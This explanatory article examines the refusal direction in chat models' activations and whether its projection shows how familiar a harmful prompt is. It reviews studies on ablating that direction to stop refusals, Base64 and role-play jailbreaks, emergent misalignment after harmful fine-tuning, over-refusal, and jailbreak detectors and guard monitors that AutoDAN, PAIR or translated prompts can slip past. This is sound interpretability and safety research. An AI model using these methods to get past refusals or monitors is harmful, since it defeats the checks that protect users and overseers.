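# Refusal direction activation strength as a measure of how familiar a harmful prompt looks

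## What is the refusal direction, and why might it show how familiar a prompt is?

A chat model is a language model trained to carry out users' requests and to decline some of them. It will usually refuse to explain how to build a bomb, for example. In 2024, researchers showed that in many open models this behaviour depends on a single direction in the model's internal activations, which have thousands of dimensions. Prompts that the model refuses tend to score higher along this refusal direction than prompts that it answers. Because models learn to refuse largely from examples, a harmful prompt's score might also show how closely the prompt resembles those examples.

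### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions, and the part that concerns refusal is called safety training. In the simplest form of safety training, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the model's weights until the refusals become probable. They also include harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse nearly everything.

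Few developers publish the data they use for safety training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. It lists 2,268,468 prompts for the first stage of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Of these, 89,642 (about 4%) are safety prompts from three public collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.

Safety training no longer relies only on pairs of requests and refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a method that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits and penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity. A model trained this way often gives a partial or redirected answer where an older model would have refused. Most of what researchers know about the refusal direction comes from models trained the older way.

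### Where the direction sits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model keeps a long vector of numbers for every token. This vector starts as a plain encoding of the token, and each layer computes two updates from the vector and adds them to it. One update comes from an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other comes from a small network that processes each token separately. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is the activation there.

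Software wraps the user's instruction in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that open the user's turn, close it and open the model's reply. The template tokens after the instruction are called post-instruction tokens. They are the same for every prompt, so any difference in the model's activations at those positions must come from attention to earlier tokens. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last of these positions, which makes them a natural place to look for signs that the model will refuse.

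### How to compute it

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the refusal direction using a contrast set, which is two groups of prompts that differ in the property of interest. One group held 128 harmful instructions drawn at random from three public collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023). The other held 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. They set aside 32 more prompts of each kind for validation, with the harmful ones taken from a fourth collection, HarmBench. The harmful instructions are short and blunt, such as a request for a guide to cheating in online exams.

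They ran the model on all the training prompts and recorded the activation at every layer $l$ and every post-instruction position $i$. At each combination they averaged the activations over the harmful prompts to get $\mu_i^{(l)}$ and over the harmless prompts to get $\nu_i^{(l)}$, and subtracted:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

The result is a difference-in-means vector, which points from the average harmless prompt towards the average harmful one. A model has one such vector for each combination of layer and post-instruction token, so Llama-3 8B, with 32 layers and five of these tokens, has 160.

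To choose one, Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on the validation prompts. They erased the candidate from the model's activations and measured how likely the model still was to begin its reply to a harmful prompt with a typical refusal token, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They also added the candidate to the activations on harmless prompts and checked that refusal became more likely than not. They chose the vector whose removal suppressed refusal most, among those that passed this second check, came from the first 80% of the layers, and could be removed with little change to the model's predictions on harmless prompts. The limit on layers excludes directions so close to the output that they only encode the opening word of a refusal. The chosen vector came from layer 12 for Llama-3 8B, at the first token after the instruction, and from layer 15 of 24 for Qwen 1.8B, at the last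 token of the template.

Dividing the chosen vector $r$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat{r}$. The refusal projection of a prompt $t$ is then the dot product of that unit vector with the prompt's activation $x(t)$ at the chosen layer and position:

$$p(t) = \hat{r} \cdot x(t)$$

As a made-up example in two dimensions, suppose the activations for harmful prompts average (5, 2) and those for harmless prompts average (1, −1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the unit vector is (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average then projects to 5.2 and the harmless average to 0.2. A new prompt with activation (3, 1) projects to 3.0, slightly closer to the harmful average. A projection means little without these two averages for comparison. Some papers instead report the cosine, which divides the projection by the length of the prompt's activation to remove the effect of that length.

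Later papers use the same formula but vary how the layer is chosen and how many prompts are used. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) picks the layer at which refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones differ most in mean projection. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses 256 prompts of each kind instead of 128. Two published projections for the same prompt and model may therefore differ if the layer, token position or contrast set differs.

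Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga.

That result establishes what the direction does, but its discoverers say its meaning remains unclear. They call "refusal direction" a functional description and say the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, have since found a distinct harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction. The selection procedure chooses a vector for how well it controls refusal, but never checks whether the order of harmful prompts along that vector means anything.

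### The familiarity hypothesis

That order might reflect familiarity because safety training covers a finite number of harmful requests. When the model refuses a request that was not among them, it must be generalizing from the ones that were, and neural networks usually generalize a learned response most strongly to inputs that they represent in a similar way. The causal evidence suggests that the refusal response appears along the refusal direction, so among equally harmful prompts, those more like the training examples should have larger projections onto it. If a prompt is already known to be harmful, a low projection could then be a sign that it lies far from the safety training data.

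The last step is the most open to doubt because it means inferring a cause (unfamiliarity) from its effect (a low score). Even if unfamiliar prompts score low, a low score is evidence of unfamiliarity only to the extent that other causes of low scores are rare.

The idea that refusal weakens with distance from the training examples is older than the refusal direction. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, used it to explain jailbreaks, which are rewordings or additions that get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so the model can understand some harmful prompts that it has not learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalization.

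The study's clearest example was Base64, a standard scheme for rewriting data as strings of letters and digits. When 32 harmful requests were encoded this way, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them, compared with 3% in plain English, and Claude v1.3 complied with 38%, compared with none in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify, because it could not follow the encoding. This type of attack only works on a model that has learned enough in pretraining to read the prompt. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, and there was evidence that its developer had trained it to refuse harmful role play. It also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play format, as one would expect if resemblance to the training examples triggered the refusal.

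Wei and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence is only suggestive, because the companies had not released their training data and outsiders could not check that it lacked Base64. They also proposed a second mechanism, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe, for instance by ordering it to begin its answer with "Absolutely! Here's". Such a jailbreak could succeed even on a request that had appeared many times in safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) keeps both mechanisms and attributes the mismatch to the model overfitting to patterns in the limited safety training data.

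The best available test with known training data used harmless prompts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, fine-tuned models to refuse a known set of harmful queries. They then had GPT-4o remove the harm from each query but keep the rest, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Finally, they reworded these harmless versions in three steps, each further from the original. One of the models was a Llama-3 whose refusals had been removed earlier. Before the fine-tuning, it refused under 4% of the prompts at every step. Afterward, it refused 71% of the closest versions and 45% of the most distant, so the drop in refusals with distance came from the training.

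A second model, Llama-2, showed a similar decline when trained on refusals alone, from refusing 95% of the closest versions to 62% of the most distant. This result is harder to interpret because Llama-2 already refused 22% of the closest versions and 3% of the most distant before the extra training, so part of the decline must reflect how alarming the prompts looked to begin with. Xue and colleagues also compared activations in Llama-2 and found that the harmless test prompts it refused were closer to the stripped-down training queries than the ones it answered were.

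The experiment supports the first half of the hypothesis, that refusal weakens as prompts move away from the training examples. It does not test the second half, because Xue and colleagues measured refusals and similarity but not projections on the refusal direction. They also did not vary the distance of harmful prompts from the training examples, which matters because a model might respond to both a prompt's meaning and its wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the two and argues that safety training ties refusal partly to wording. When the harm is removed from a prompt, only the wording and the harmless subject matter can trigger a refusal, so harmful meaning cannot mask the effect of familiarity. In a harmful prompt, the meaning may be enough to keep the projection high even when the wording is unfamiliar.

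### Familiar to what?

So far, "familiar" has meant close to the safety training data by some stated measure of distance, and the hypothesis depends on that meaning. Two other bodies of text could also affect the projection, and their influence is easy to mistake for that of the safety data.

A prompt's score depends partly on the contrast set. Researchers choose the 128 harmful prompts used to compute the direction, and these usually have no known connection with the developer's training data, though the developer may have used the same public collections. A prompt might therefore score low only because it looks unlike AdvBench. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for Gemma-2-9B-IT from 11 sets of prompts that call for refusal. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a cosine of 0.5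 means they are 60 degrees apart. Some of the sets contained requests that were vague or beyond the model's abilities, and the directions for safety refusals were closer to one another. Yet adding any of the 11 directions to the model's activations increased refusal in much the same way. This causal test therefore doesn't determine which direction to use for scoring prompts, and different directions can give different scores.

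A prompt can also be familiar because it resembles the pretraining text. A Base64 request is familiar in this sense if the model can decode it, though it probably doesn't resemble the safety data. A request in a code the model can't decode resembles neither, and its low projection onto the refusal direction might show only that the model failed to decode it.

Some refusal also seems to come from pretraining rather than safety training. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) gave 200 harmful requests directly to base models, which have not yet had instruction or safety training. The Qwen base model refused 97.5% of them, the LLaMA one 47.5% and the Ministral one 29.5%, probably because pretraining data now includes safety-related examples or has been filtered for safety. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a refusal direction can be extracted from base models too.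 For a model like Qwen, the examples that taught refusal may be scattered through the pretraining text, so a list of safety training prompts would miss them.

### Why anyone would want such a score

People who build safety test sets have the most to gain from knowing which individual prompts are new to a model. A test set is supposed to show how a model will respond to harmful requests it has not seen before. If the test prompts closely resemble the training prompts, a high refusal rate may reflect little more than memory. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that models may already have seen test items that were supposed to be held out. It also includes distribution shift, a systematic difference between training and test inputs, among the problems that safety evaluation should address.

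The direct way to check whether a model has seen an item is to compare the item with the training data. The Olmo developers did this to keep test questions out of their fine-tuning data. They flagged a match when at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences also appeared in a single training example. This kind of matching requires the training data and can miss paraphrases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, finds that methods based on the probabilities a model assigns to a text also detect verbatim overlap better than rewordings. Using a strong language model to look for rephrased items works better on paraphrases, but it takes a lot of compute and also requires the training data.

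A refusal projection would avoid most of this. It needs no training data or generated answers, but it requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Arditi and colleagues report that choosing the direction takes about an hour for their largest models, and after that each new prompt needs only one pass through part of the network and one dot product.

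## How does a projection differ from a measured distance to the training data?

The refusal projection measures only how far an activation extends in one direction, while a distance to the training data depends on all the numbers in the activation (4,096 in Llama-3 8B). Two prompts can therefore have the same projection even if one closely resembles the training data and the other does not.

### What the projection leaves out

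Let $m$ be the average activation over a set of training prompts, $x$ the activation of a new prompt and $\hat{r}$ the unit-length refusal direction. The difference $x - m$ is the sum of a part along $\hat{r}$ and a remainder at right angles to it, written $(x - m)_\perp$. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the squared distance:

$$\lVert x - m \rVert^2 = (\hat{r} \cdot x - \hat{r} \cdot m)^2 + \lVert (x - m)_\perp \rVert^2$$

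The first term is the squared gap between the new prompt's refusal projection and the average projection of the training prompts. The second term covers differences in all the remaining dimensions (4,095 for Llama-3 8B), and changing it does not affect the projection.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the refusal direction runs along the first axis, the harmful training prompts average (4, 0) and the harmless ones average (0, 0). A prompt's projection is then its first coordinate.

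| Prompt | Activation | Projection | Distance to harmful mean | Distance to harmless mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful request | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmful request in an unfamiliar form | (4, 6) | 4 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Familiar harmless request | (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmful request translated into an unfamiliar language | (1, 3) | 1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The requests at (4, 0) and (4, 6) have the same projection, but the first is at the harmful mean and the second is 6 units away. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a prompt is familiar. The requests at (0, 0) and (1, 3) both score low, the first because it is harmless and the second because translation has moved it away from the harmful training prompts. A harmless request in a strange format, for example at (0, 6), would also score low. So a low score can mean that a prompt is harmless, unfamiliar or both.

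The familiarity hypothesis is about prompts already known to be harmful, which removes some of this ambiguity. However, the unfamiliarity of the request at (4, 6) still doesn't affect its score. For the hypothesis to hold, unfamiliar harmful prompts must behave like the one at (1, 3), with activations that have a smaller projection onto the refusal direction, not just a sideways shift. We can't tell from the geometry whether they do.

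Distance to a single mean can also mislead. The familiar harmless request and the translated harmful one are almost equally far from the harmful mean, at 4 and 4.2 units. Because safety training also includes harmless prompts, the distance to the nearer mean is more useful. That distance is 0 for the harmless request and 3.2 for the translated one. Distance also grows on both sides of a mean. A prompt at (9, 0) would have a higher projection than any in the table but would be 5 units from the harmful mean, so an unusually high projection could also indicate unfamiliarity.

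Arditi and colleagues note that the refusal vector's length before normalization is the distance between the harmful and harmless means. In this example, that distance is 4. It provides a scale for judging projections, but it doesn't measure how far any single prompt lies from either group.

Ordinary classifiers can have a similar blind spot. In *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) analysed a linear model with many more input dimensions than training examples. The model uses the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. Those weights are a combination of the training examples, so any part of a new input that is at right angles to all of them contributes nothing to the output. A method that uses only outputs, such as the model's confidence, can't detect that part, however large it is.

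They instead labeled the new inputs with the model's own predictions, trained a fresh copy on those labels and measured how far its weights ended up from those of a reference model. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, this distance explained 97% of the variation in error rates between test sets, compared with 94% for the best existing method. The advantage came mainly from the hardest test sets, where confidence-based methods often predicted too few errors. The refusal projection comes from a middle layer instead of the output, but it is also a single linear measurement, so it likewise misses anything at right angles to the refusal direction.

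### Ways to measure distance directly

A direct measure needs a reference set of training prompts and a space in which to compare them, usually the model's activation space. The simplest option is distance to the centroid, the average of the training activations. This can be straight-line (Euclidean) distance or cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two activations and ignores their lengths. A centroid is a poor summary when the data form separate clusters. If half the safety prompts concern weapons and half concern fraud, their average may lie in a region that contains no prompts.

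Nearest-neighbour measures compare a new prompt with the individual training prompts closest to it. In their study of over-refusal, Xue and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between a test prompt and its 5, 10, 15 or 20 closest matches among the stripped-down training queries. Such measures require storing an activation for every training prompt and searching through them.

The third common choice, Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how much the training data vary in each direction:

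$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - m)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training activations, which records how much they vary along each axis and how much the axes vary together. If the axes vary independently, the formula divides each difference by the standard deviation on its axis before combining them. Suppose the harmful training prompts in the two-dimensional example have a standard deviation of 1 along the refusal direction and 3 at right angles to it. The prompt at (4, 6) is then 2 standard deviations from the harmful mean. A prompt at (1, 0) is 3 standard deviations away, although its Euclidean distance is half as large.

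Activations seem to vary unusually little along the refusal direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that, in an OLMo-3 chat model, the variance along this direction is in the lowest tenth compared with random directions matched to the model's activations. In the base model, the equivalent harmful-minus-harmless direction was at about the 37th percentile, so the chat model's low variance seems to have come with later training. In such a chat model, Euclidean distance mostly reflects other directions, while Mahalanobis distance magnifies small departures along the refusal direction.

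*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the same effect. Its detector measures how an activation changes from one layer to the next and divides each coordinate of that change by its usual standard deviation. This gives more weight to coordinates that barely move on clean inputs, where the paper finds the clearest anomalies. A large Mahalanobis distance could therefore partly reflect the refusal score, so the two aren't always independent evidence.

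Unlike in the two-dimensional picture, hardly any data in a space with many dimensions lie near their own mean, because small deviations in each dimension add up. With 1,024 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, almost every point is about 32 units from the mean. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 10,000 safe instructions converted to 1,024-dimensional vectors. The vectors formed a thin shell around their mean, with almost none in the middle. A raw distance therefore means little until we compare it with the distances of ordinary training prompts, and a prompt much nearer the mean than the rest would also be unusual.

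Ganguly and colleagues also measured how well distance from safe text distinguishes toxic text from safe text. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores above a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is chance. Euclidean distance reached 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance 0.944. Their vectors came from separate text-embedding models, so the results concern how typical a text is in general, not how familiar it is to a particular chat model. Their full detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, and uses neighbour counts to judge whether a new text falls among the safe prompts.

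### Distance and the effects of fine-tuning

The best evidence that distance in activation space is related to what a model learned comes from harmful fine-tuning, where experimenters know the training data because they chose it. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked whether one could predict which questions would get harmful answers.

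The researchers fine-tuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families. Each run used one of four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They used 12 of the 24 possible pairings of model and dataset. For test questions, they drew 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user conversations, and kept the 822 that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way.

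Before the harmful fine-tuning, Li and colleagues ran the original chat model on the training and test prompts and recorded its middle-layer activations at the last token of each prompt. They then measured the cosine distance from each test prompt to the centroid of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they used GPT-5.4 to rate the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 100. They sorted the test prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20 and compared each group's distance with its average harmfulness.

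Answers were more harmful when the prompts were closer to the fine-tuning data. The mean Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.73 across the 12 settings. For the original models' answers, it was only −0.07, so the pattern was mostly absent before fine-tuning.

These figures overstate how well distance would work on a single prompt. Averaging within groups removes much of the variation between individual prompts. Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each setting, though the relationship appeared at many other layers. The ratings were noisy too, with a correlation of 0.60 between GPT-5.4's scores and human scores on a sample of 200 answers.

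The open-endedness of a prompt is also a confound. A request to write a poem, for example, leaves the model more freedom than a request to translate a sentence, and so more opportunity to say something harmful. In the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, probably because requests for advice are open-ended themselves. Distance could therefore reflect open-endedness in eight of the 12 settings. The other four used insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no strong link between open-endedness and distance, and distance still predicted harmfulness.

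A comparison with prompting suggests that the fine-tuning itself was responsible for the correlation. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning on insecure code with instructing the original model to be evil, using four models and the unfiltered set of 2,000 prompts. The average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the instruction. In Olmo, however, the correlation was −0.65 after fine-tuning and −0.66 with the instruction, so the pattern in that model may come partly from the prompts themselves.

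The choice of distance can reverse the sign of the correlation. For Gemma fine-tuned on insecure code, cosine distance gave the expected negative correlation and Euclidean distance gave a positive one. Gemma's activations at that layer all point in nearly the same direction but differ greatly in length, so Euclidean distance mostly measured length. Longer activations happened to go with more harmful answers. An ordinary refusal projection also depends on activation length, which is a reason to check it against the cosine version.

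Distance poorly predicted how harmful the answers would be when the meaning of the prompt stayed the same. Li and colleagues wrote 100 paraphrases of each of eight questions and tested whether distance predicted which paraphrases would draw more harmful answers. The correlations were −0.23, −0.03 and +0.07 across three fine-tuned models. Appending random tokens to the questions gave similarly weak correlations, from −0.06 to −0.12. The random tokens did affect the answers, since the harmfulness of answers to a single question varied by more than 50 points on average.

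Li and colleagues got better results with a direction in the activations of the model before fine-tuning. They used the 822 original test prompts to fit this direction so that projections onto it matched the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers as closely as possible. Projections onto this direction correlated with harmfulness at 0.33 to 0.42 across paraphrases and 0.53 to 0.75 across the random additions. They also tried a misalignment direction computed as a difference in means, much as researchers compute the refusal direction. It did worse than the fitted direction in all six tests, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.69.

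So a projection can contain information about a model's behaviour that a scalar distance discards. But the direction that did this reliably was fitted to the behaviour it had to predict, whereas the refusal direction comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. Predicting behaviour is also a different task from measuring familiarity. The finding more relevant to the familiarity hypothesis is that the effect of training fades as prompts with different meanings get further from the training data. Li and colleagues did not test whether the same holds when developers train a model to refuse, or whether it would show up in the refusal projection.

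### Distance between patterns of refusal scores

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, built a jailbreak detector that combines projection and distance. For each prompt, it computes the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3 8B, for each of the last five tokens. It then measures how unusual the pattern of these 15 refusal scores is.

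Derya and Sunar calculated the mean and covariance of these patterns for 100 harmless prompts and, separately, for 100 plainly harmful ones. The detector, which needs no examples of jailbreaks, measures a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to each group and keeps the smaller one. It flags the prompt if this distance exceeds a threshold that about 95% of the harmless and harmful examples fall below.

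The median distance was 2.7 for new harmless prompts, 2.7 for new harmful ones and 7.1 for one class of jailbreak, in which an algorithm adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. The detector caught all 164 of these jailbreaks. Plain harmful and harmless prompts lie at opposite ends of the refusal scale but are equally typical of their own groups. An intermediate score can look unremarkable at one layer, but the jailbreaks stood out because their scores fell between the two groups at layer 18 and moved towards the harmful group by layer 32, a combination that neither group showed.

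Results varied more on other jailbreaks. The detector caught every prompt in five of nine standard classes, including requests in Zulu and in Base64. It caught only 72% of prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks automatically, and 58% of those from PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. Derya and Sunar, who tested only one model, attribute the misses on PAIR to its natural wording, which produces activations close to those of harmless prompts.

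The reference groups came from Alpaca and HarmBench, so the distances measure how far a prompt is from those collections, not from Llama-3's safety training data. Using actual safety training prompts as the reference groups would bring the method closer to measuring familiarity, but only for the aspects of a prompt that affect its refusal scores.

### When the unfamiliar prompt is harmless

A detector that flags unfamiliar prompts will also flag new prompts that are safe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this problem can be. To know exactly what was familiar, they trained their own guard models, which are separate models that classify a conversation as safe or unsafe. The training set contained 85,164 labelled conversations and left out seven kinds of failure, such as insecure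 code and lying about tool use. They then added a Mahalanobis detector that compared each new conversation with the safe part of the training set.

With thresholds set so that 1% of familiar safe conversations triggered a false alarm, the guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of the unfamiliar failures on average. Adding the distance raised this to 44.8%. Feng and colleagues also plotted the activations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5-32B, and familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Adding the distance improved detection most, in proportional terms, for conversations far from that line, as one would expect if it captured displacement at right angles to the line, which a safe-or-unsafe score misses. These improvements could be tiny in absolute terms. For insecure code, the Gemma model's detection rate rose from 0% to 1.8%.

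When safe conversations were translated into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the distance added it flagged 98.4%. The detector correctly identified the Swahili text as unlike its training data, but the mistake was to treat that as a reason for suspicion. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the false alarm rate to 7.6%, while the detection rate for real failures stayed at 44.8%.

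*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) raises the same objection to JailDAM, an earlier detector for models that accept both images and text. JailDAM learns only from safe inputs. In its original test, 95% of the inputs it flagged were malicious. This share fell to 57% when the test included unfamiliar but safe material, such as questions about medical images.

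The paper's remedy is contrastive scoring, which compares a prompt's distance to safe examples with its distance to malicious ones:

$$s(x) = D_{\text{safe}}(x) - D_{\text{malicious}}(x)$$

A prompt far from both groups scores near zero, and only one closer to the malicious examples scores high. Applying this idea to JailDAM raised its AUC from 0.79 to 0.92 on a harder benchmark. Versions that used the model's own activations reached 0.98 or 0.99 on LLaVA, an open model for images and text, though they still flagged 10% to 15% of harmless inputs on average.

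Contrastive scoring reduces false alarms by giving up much of the information about familiarity. The simplest version makes this plain. Take the harmful mean $\mu$ and the harmless mean $\nu$ from which the refusal direction was computed, and subtract one squared Euclidean distance from the other:

$$\lVert x - \nu \rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2 = 2 \lVert r \rVert \, p(x) + \lVert \nu \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2$$

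Only the refusal projection $p(x)$ on the right-hand side varies between requests. The part of each distance at right angles to the refusal direction is the same for both means, so it cancels. In the two-dimensional example, the familiar request at (4, 0) and the unfamiliar one at (4, 6) both get a contrastive score of 16. A refusal projection is therefore better understood as a contrast between two distances than as a distance to either group. The published detectors use Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distances, for which the cancellation is only partial, but they also lose some information about how far a request is from both groups in order to contrast one group with the other.

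Contrastive scores can therefore miss harmful prompts that don't resemble the known malicious examples. The detectors in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* failed on jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation until they were given 5 to 10 examples. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a contrastive Mahalanobis score from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. They found that jailbreaks often overlapped with the benign region at the end of the prompt and moved towards the malicious region only as the model wrote its answer. A score taken at the end of the prompt, where researchers usually read the refusal projection, would miss that movement.

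### The missing test

No published study appears to have regressed refusal projections on measured distance to a model's safety training data. The over-refusal experiment by Xue and colleagues comes closest, but it did not include projections. A direct test would need a chat model with public weights, its safety training prompts and a set of new harmful prompts. The safety training prompts are usually missing, but Olmo 3's published data would supply them.

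Such a study would have to avoid a circular result. The projection is one of the terms in the distance, so if both come from the same activations, prompts that score well below the harmful mean will be further from it by definition. Low scores would then go with large distances in the regression even if familiarity had no influence on refusal. The study could prevent this by using only the part of the distance at right angles to the refusal direction. It could also measure distance in the model before safety training, much as Li and colleagues measured it before harmful fine-tuning, or in a separate text-embedding model.

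The new prompts would also need to be equally harmful, or the study would need to rate each one for harm, because milder requests may score lower however familiar they are. If distance still predicted the projection after those adjustments, that would directly support the familiarity hypothesis. Researchers could treat a low score as a sign of unfamiliarity only if the relationship were strong enough to hold for individual prompts, not just for group averages.

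## Does the refusal direction read harm or the decision to refuse?

The refusal direction mostly reflects the decision to refuse. When a model accepts a harmful request, the refusal projection tends to be low, but other activations from the same prompt can still mark the request as harmful. A low projection can therefore mean either that the model didn't represent the harm or that it did but didn't refuse. Most of the evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied the open chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

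### What changes between the instruction and the reply

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the chat template. Both positions can attend to the whole instruction, but only the second comes after the template tokens. On harmful instructions from AdvBench, all three models refused less often when the prompt omitted the template tokens.

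| Model | Refusal rate with template tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

The request was complete with or without the closing template tokens, so part of the refusal response seems to form only at those tokens. The drop could also occur simply because a prompt without them is an unusual format for a chat model.

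To find out what each position encodes, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful instructions that the model refused and of harmless ones that it accepted. They then scored each new activation $h$ by which average it was closer to in angle:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score means the prompt is grouped with the refused harmful instructions. The score reduces to a measurement along a single direction, as does the difference between two squared distances.

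The prompts used to compute the averages can't show whether the direction tracks harm or refusal, because the model refuses all the harmful ones and accepts all the harmless ones. Harmful instructions that the model accepts and harmless instructions that it refuses can help show which one the direction tracks. For instance, Llama 3 refused a harmless question about how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy.

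At the last token of the instruction, the mismatched prompts grouped by harmfulness. On average, accepted harmful instructions were closer to the refused harmful ones, and refused harmless instructions were closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the last template token, prompts instead grouped by whether the model refused them. This change appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of mismatched prompt grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last instruction token.

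The choice of prompts may explain part of this contrast. The models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench when the template was complete, so the accepted harmful prompts for the template position came largely from a third collection, SORRY-Bench. For the instruction position, the researchers could also use AdvBench prompts that the models accepted without the template tokens. Many of the refused harmful prompts used to compute the averages also came from AdvBench, so some accepted prompts may have been closer to the harmful average at that position because they came from the same collection.

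This problem affects a second analysis less because every prompt in it gets both scores, each averaged over all layers. In Llama 2, refused harmless prompts had clearly negative harmfulness scores, while many but not all accepted harmful prompts had positive ones.

### Two directions at a wide angle

The harmfulness direction is the mean activation for harmful instructions minus the mean for harmless ones, both taken at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its average cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues report that the activations of new refused instructions have an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted instructions average −0.14.

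Other papers have found similarly wide angles. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* gives a cosine of 0.16 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared a harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies refusal in a multilingual model, and the cosine was at most 0.10 at every layer.

These angles are weaker evidence of separate concepts than they look. In the four models that *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* covers, activations vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the template token where the model commits to a reply, compared with more than 30 at instruction tokens. Directions from such different positions will often be nearly perpendicular whatever they represent. When the same study computed both directions at the instruction token of GPT-OSS, their cosine was 0.977, because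 the refused prompts were largely the same as the harmful ones.

Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, gives a more direct test. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction raised this to as much as 100%. The harmfulness direction had much less effect on refusal in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Even a large effect wouldn't settle the question, because a direction could cause refusal either by making the model represent the request as harmful or by triggering refusal directly.

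### The reply-inversion experiment

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which those two effects lead to opposite answers. They rewrote each instruction as a statement of what the user wants, then asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Refusals tend to open with words like "No", and helpful replies with words like "Certainly".

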